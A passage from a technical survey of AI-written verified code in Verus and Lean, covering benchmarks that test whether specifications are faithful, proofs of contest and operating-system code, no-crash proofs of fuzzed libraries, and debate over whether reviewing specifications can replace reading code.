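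These flaws don't affect the benchmark specifications, which people wrote. Even `calcR` could be a useful exemplar for benchmark tasks. Its code and proof are a reasonable answer to its specification, and it demonstrates Verus syntax and a way to avoid overflow. It is a wrong translation, but the model doesn't see the Dafny source when it solves a benchmark task.

### Testing whether a specification is faithful

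Running the original Dafny program with n = 4 would have exposed the error in `calcR`, because the program returns 2 and the Verus postcondition requires 10. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation built around tests of this kind. The three researchers who wrote AlphaVerus also worked on it. The evaluation has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site. In each task, a model is given a problem in ordinary English and has to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus.

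The evaluation tests whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. In one example from the paper, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. For the number 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the answer is position 1, counting from zero. A postcondition that only requires the list to contain 20 at the returned position would also accept position 3, so a test with that wrong output reveals that the postcondition doesn't require the first position.

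Many of the tests come from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs. Verus specifications are logical statements and don't normally run as code, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles some of them into ordinary Rust. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on a test, and runs the compiled version if the result is inconclusive.

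In May 2026 the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, and three open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Without the tests that used invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%, so many of its specifications failed only because they were too permissive. Writing the specification was often harder than solving the problem. GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

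The team also tried the simpler approach of asking a language model to judge the specifications. GPT-5.3 Codex, judging its own work, approved 49 (26%) of the 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong. AlphaVerus's comparison model has an easier job in one respect, because it compares two formal specifications instead of a formal one with an English description. But it also judges output from the same model, and the result supports the suspicion that a model judging its own work will miss a fair number of errors.

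Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, added logical comparison to testing. They gave models working Rust code and asked for a specification and proof, using 762 tasks that already had reference specifications. Of these tasks, 53 came from AlphaVerus's collection. Besides running tests and looking for trivial conditions, they had Verus try to prove four statements about each new specification:

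- It accepts every input that the reference accepts.
- It accepts no other inputs.
- Its postcondition implies the reference postcondition.
- The reference postcondition implies its postcondition.

If all four hold, the specifications are equivalent. For `calcR`, with the Dafny original as the reference, the last two would both fail, because at n = 4 one postcondition requires 10 and the other requires 2.

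Across four systems and five models, Verus accepted 7,081 programs suitable for these checks, but only 42.3% passed all of them. The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs. Of those that passed every available test, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The rest aren't necessarily wrong, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that a program differs from the reference. For 55% of the flagged programs, a failed proof attempt was the only evidence against them.

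One of the four systems, an adapted version of AlphaVerus running on Llama 4 Maverick with examples in the prompt, produced 224 accepted programs. About 117 of them (52%) passed the tests and were proved equivalent to the reference. StarVerus, a system from the same research group as VerusEval, produced 487 accepted programs with the same model, and about 231 (47%) met that standard. StarVerus looks more than twice as good when judged by the number of accepted programs, but its accepted specifications were no more likely to be right. These figures come from one attempt per task at writing specifications for existing code, so they don't measure the quality of AlphaVerus's Dafny translations.

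Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 reference specifications that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. The 762 tasks include 115 from HumanEval-Verus and MBPP, the benchmarks on which AlphaVerus was scored. The paper sorts the defects by type rather than source, so it does not show whether any affect those benchmarks. One faulty reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. A comment in the file attributed the omission to translation from Dafny. All 11 accepted specifications that models had written for the task included the missing requirement, and after the researchers added it to the reference, 10 of the 11 proved equivalent to it.

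## Larger programs and real software: how AI-written verified code has fared since

AlphaVerus wrote one function at a time, mostly for short exercises. Researchers have since tried AI-written proofs on contest problems, parts of operating systems and widely used libraries. In most of this work, people supplied the specification, the code or both.

### Competition problems

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, built a benchmark from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for competitive programming. The problems call for techniques such as dynamic programming and generally need more proof than the exercises on which Aggarwal and colleagues scored AlphaVerus. The first version appeared in May 2026 with 946 problems in its main set, and a revision has 1,006. Each problem comes with an English description, a Verus specification that experts reviewed, Rust code that the website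 accepted, and a proof. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, scored as follows with one attempt per task and no error messages:

| Task | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Write code from the description | 92.18% | 97.51% |
| Write a specification from the description | 48.31% | 57.16% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 13.95% | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description | 5.29% | 6.76% |

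Xie and colleagues guarded against weak specifications more thoroughly than AlphaVerus did. At least two experts reviewed each problem, and a tool called Post2Exe turned 85% of the postconditions into programs that the team could run on deliberately wrong outputs. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent, but the postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

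By October, proof writing was no longer the obstacle. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for all 1,007 problems that the benchmark's repository then held. They used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, in place of Verus:

1. A conversion program, or an AI agent where that failed, restates the Verus specification in the format of their tool, Rust-Prover.
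2. Two other tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean. A loop becomes a recursive function, and arithmetic that might overflow becomes an operation that can fail.
3. Rust-Prover turns each specification into one or more theorems, 1,325 in all. A typical theorem states that for every permitted input the program returns a result that meets the postcondition.
4. Automatic proof methods run first, and agents using Claude Opus 5.5 complete the rest. An agent can submit a proof up to 40 times and read the errors after each failure, but it can't change the code or the theorem.

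The proofs still depend on the kind of invariant that Verus needs. In one problem, the program must return an integer with its digits reversed, or 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The code moves digits one by one from the number `cur` to the result `res`. The agent's invariant was that neither `cur` nor `res` is negative and that continuing from their current values gives the expected answer. The benchmark's Verus proof, which the agent had not seen, uses essentially the same invariant.

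The whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs on the first official submission, although agents could test drafts any number of times beforehand.

The use of Lean can't account for most of the rise from 14% to 100%, because the agents also had a newer model and feedback from the checker. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, allowing up to 10 rounds on each. It proved 49 of them, 18 on the first attempt. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training. There were no existing Lean proofs of these theorems to copy, so the main result is better evidence of ability.

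AlphaVerus also relied on feedback from a verifier, but it needed many attempts and a growing pool of solved examples. The newer models needed less of both. In a second run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 attempted those it failed to prove. Neither model could consult proofs of the other theorems, though their instructions contained worked examples. Together they again proved all 1,325. On a sample of ten theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

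Lean checks the proof, but it can't check whether the translated problem matches the original. Serbanuta and colleagues tested 658 of the restated specifications on correct and wrong outputs. For the other 349, they relied mainly on review by an agent, and in two groups totalling 178 they describe reviewing only 20 from each. They also ran the translated code for 105 problems on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. About 900 translations had no such test. For 27 problems, they had to rewrite part of the code or specification before it would translate, for example by replacing a floating-point square root with a whole-number one. They found no errors in any of this, but a reader has to trust the translations as well as Lean's check of the proofs.

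The agents also had an easier task than AlphaVerus, which had to write the code as well as the proof. GPT-5.5's scores suggest that writing the code would have added little difficulty. Writing the specifications would probably have added more, since the model got 43% of them wrong in the revised benchmark.

### Functions from real systems

A function in an operating system depends on many definitions elsewhere, unlike a self-contained contest problem. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight open-source systems that experts had already verified with Verus. The systems include a memory allocator, a key-value store, the Atmosphere operating system, and Anvil, which covers controllers for the server-management software Kubernetes.

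Each task is to prove one function or lemma. The researchers copied everything it depends on into a single file, removed the proof annotations and had Verus assume that all the other functions meet their specifications. They used AlphaVerus's 247 translations as one of their comparisons:

| Average per task | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus translations | 8 | 4 | 38 |
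| VeruSAGE-Bench | 498 | 54 | 954 |

The proofs also use different techniques. Loop invariants account for about three of the four lines of proof in an average AlphaVerus translation, but only about one of the 54 in a system task. System proofs depend more on induction and on helper lemmas, which AlphaVerus's translations rarely use. Its exemplars would therefore have been of little help in writing system proofs.

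Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of agent. The first was a general coding agent with a short prompt, access to Verus and its standard library, and a checker that detected changes to the task. The second extended AutoVerus, a system built for Verus, and used a planner to choose among more than 16 agents specialised for jobs such as arithmetic. It stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

| Model | General coding agent | Agent built for Verus |
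|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not reported |

Expert guidance more than doubled the weakest model's score, but the Claude models did better without it, perhaps partly because of the time limit. Still, these results suggest that much of the complexity of 2024's systems made up for weaknesses in the models of that time.

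Opus 4.5 had the best result, proving 93% of Atmosphere's tasks. It probably didn't rely on memorised proofs, because Atmosphere's code was not public when the models were trained. The models also completed 33 proofs in an operating-system project that human experts had not yet finished.

The benchmark gives the models substantial help. Experts had already designed each system so that a proof was possible, written the specifications, and, in 460 tasks, broken the proof into lemmas. The models saw the lemmas' statements but not their proofs. When the researchers removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87% and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. On the Anvil controllers, the hardest project, Opus 4.5 completed only 41% of the proofs without lemmas, at an average cost of $96 per task. None of these experiments tested whether a model could design and specify such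 a system itself.

### Security properties of existing libraries

Most software has no formal specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a way around this. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had Claude prove that 123 compiled open-source libraries have certain security properties.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test includes a small program that passes each input to the library. The test implies that no input should crash the library, but fuzzing can try only some inputs. According to the Russian-language news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted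 these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote proofs covering every input up to a size limit. The proofs came to about 180 million lines for Rocq, another proof checker. The proof for one binary of 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that each of the 239 test programs exits normally on inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. This is much narrower than full correctness. A decompression library could satisfy it while returning the wrong file every time, as long as it never crashed and no assertion checked the contents.

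The project had some stronger results. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. The team also generated a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and applied Verus to it.

While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. The bugs included logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Even someone who doubts the proofs can use these findings, because a developer can reproduce a crash without understanding Rocq.

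Taking specifications from existing tests avoids the main weakness of AlphaVerus's translations, because the language model doesn't write the specifications. But the guarantees apply only to the chosen entry points, so they don't cover library code that the tests never reach. They also hold within a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design less common than the x86 chips in most servers and desktop computers. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't apply to an x86 version of the same library.

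Other researchers have started on that problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. It is a first demonstration on a single binary and does not yet extend to a comparable set of libraries.

### Approving the intent instead of reading the code

If AI can write both code and proof, a person's remaining job is to decide what the code should do. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype for this kind of "proof-driven development", built with Microsoft Research. The tool reads a team's code, asks questions about the planned feature and records the answers in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." Two people must approve this record. The tool turns the parts it can formalise into a Verus specification, and Verus checks the coding agent's work against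 it. Tests cover the rest, including third-party libraries that Verus can't examine. If the specification contradicts itself, the tool refers the contradiction back to the team.

GitHub Next requires human approval because a model that writes its own specification tends to write one that almost any program would satisfy, a failure its developers call "vibe verification". AlphaVerus had the same problem when its translations passed with trivial specifications, and it uses an automatic filter to remove them.

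Verus exposed existing bugs in the login code of Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust, and then proved that the code met its specification. According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), the developer reviewed only the intent and did not read the generated code line by line. The tool's own developers ran this trial on one small application.

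Critics object that a proof covers only its specification and its model of the system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites evidence that AI gets both wrong. When researchers asked Claude to model the coordination algorithm in Etcd, a database, it essentially reproduced a textbook version that had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real software.

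In their example of a bad specification, a model was given the false claim that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). It wrote a Lean theorem in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. An impossible precondition in Verus would likewise let any code pass.

The point about models applies less to Verus than to tools that check a separate description of a program, because Verus, like Lean, lets a programmer prove a specification directly about the implementation, as Crichton explains. The point about specifications still applies fully. In PDD Kit, people approve plain-language text and software converts it to Verus, so they could miss an error in the conversion. Agarwal and colleagues' tests suggest that such errors are common even with the best AI models.

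Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would replace the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of the properties proved and the assumptions made. Keles is optimistic about the field but notes that even celebrated verified systems have had bugs. For the library proofs, a reader must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

An experiment described in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) supports both positions. In 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean, the application code produced no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

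Supporters reply to the critics that people must check something, and that a statement of intent can take less work to check than the code. The evidence for this is thin. GitHub Next labels its diagram of the time saved "illustrative, not measured". *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes the first-hand experience of an engineer at Amazon Web Services. Brooker spent about three hours, and an AI coding agent about a day, on a small library that stops two programs from changing the same data at once. Brooker has not read any of the implementation, but expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else in a 30-year career. This is an expectation about one library rather than a count of bugs found in use.

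Specifications can also be long. The average VeruSAGE-Bench task has 498 lines of specification and 402 other lines, not counting proof. Much of that specification describes internal parts of the system, which a reviewer could skip if only the outermost guarantees mattered. Reviewing the specification instead of the code more plausibly saves work for a login rule like the one about admin tokens.
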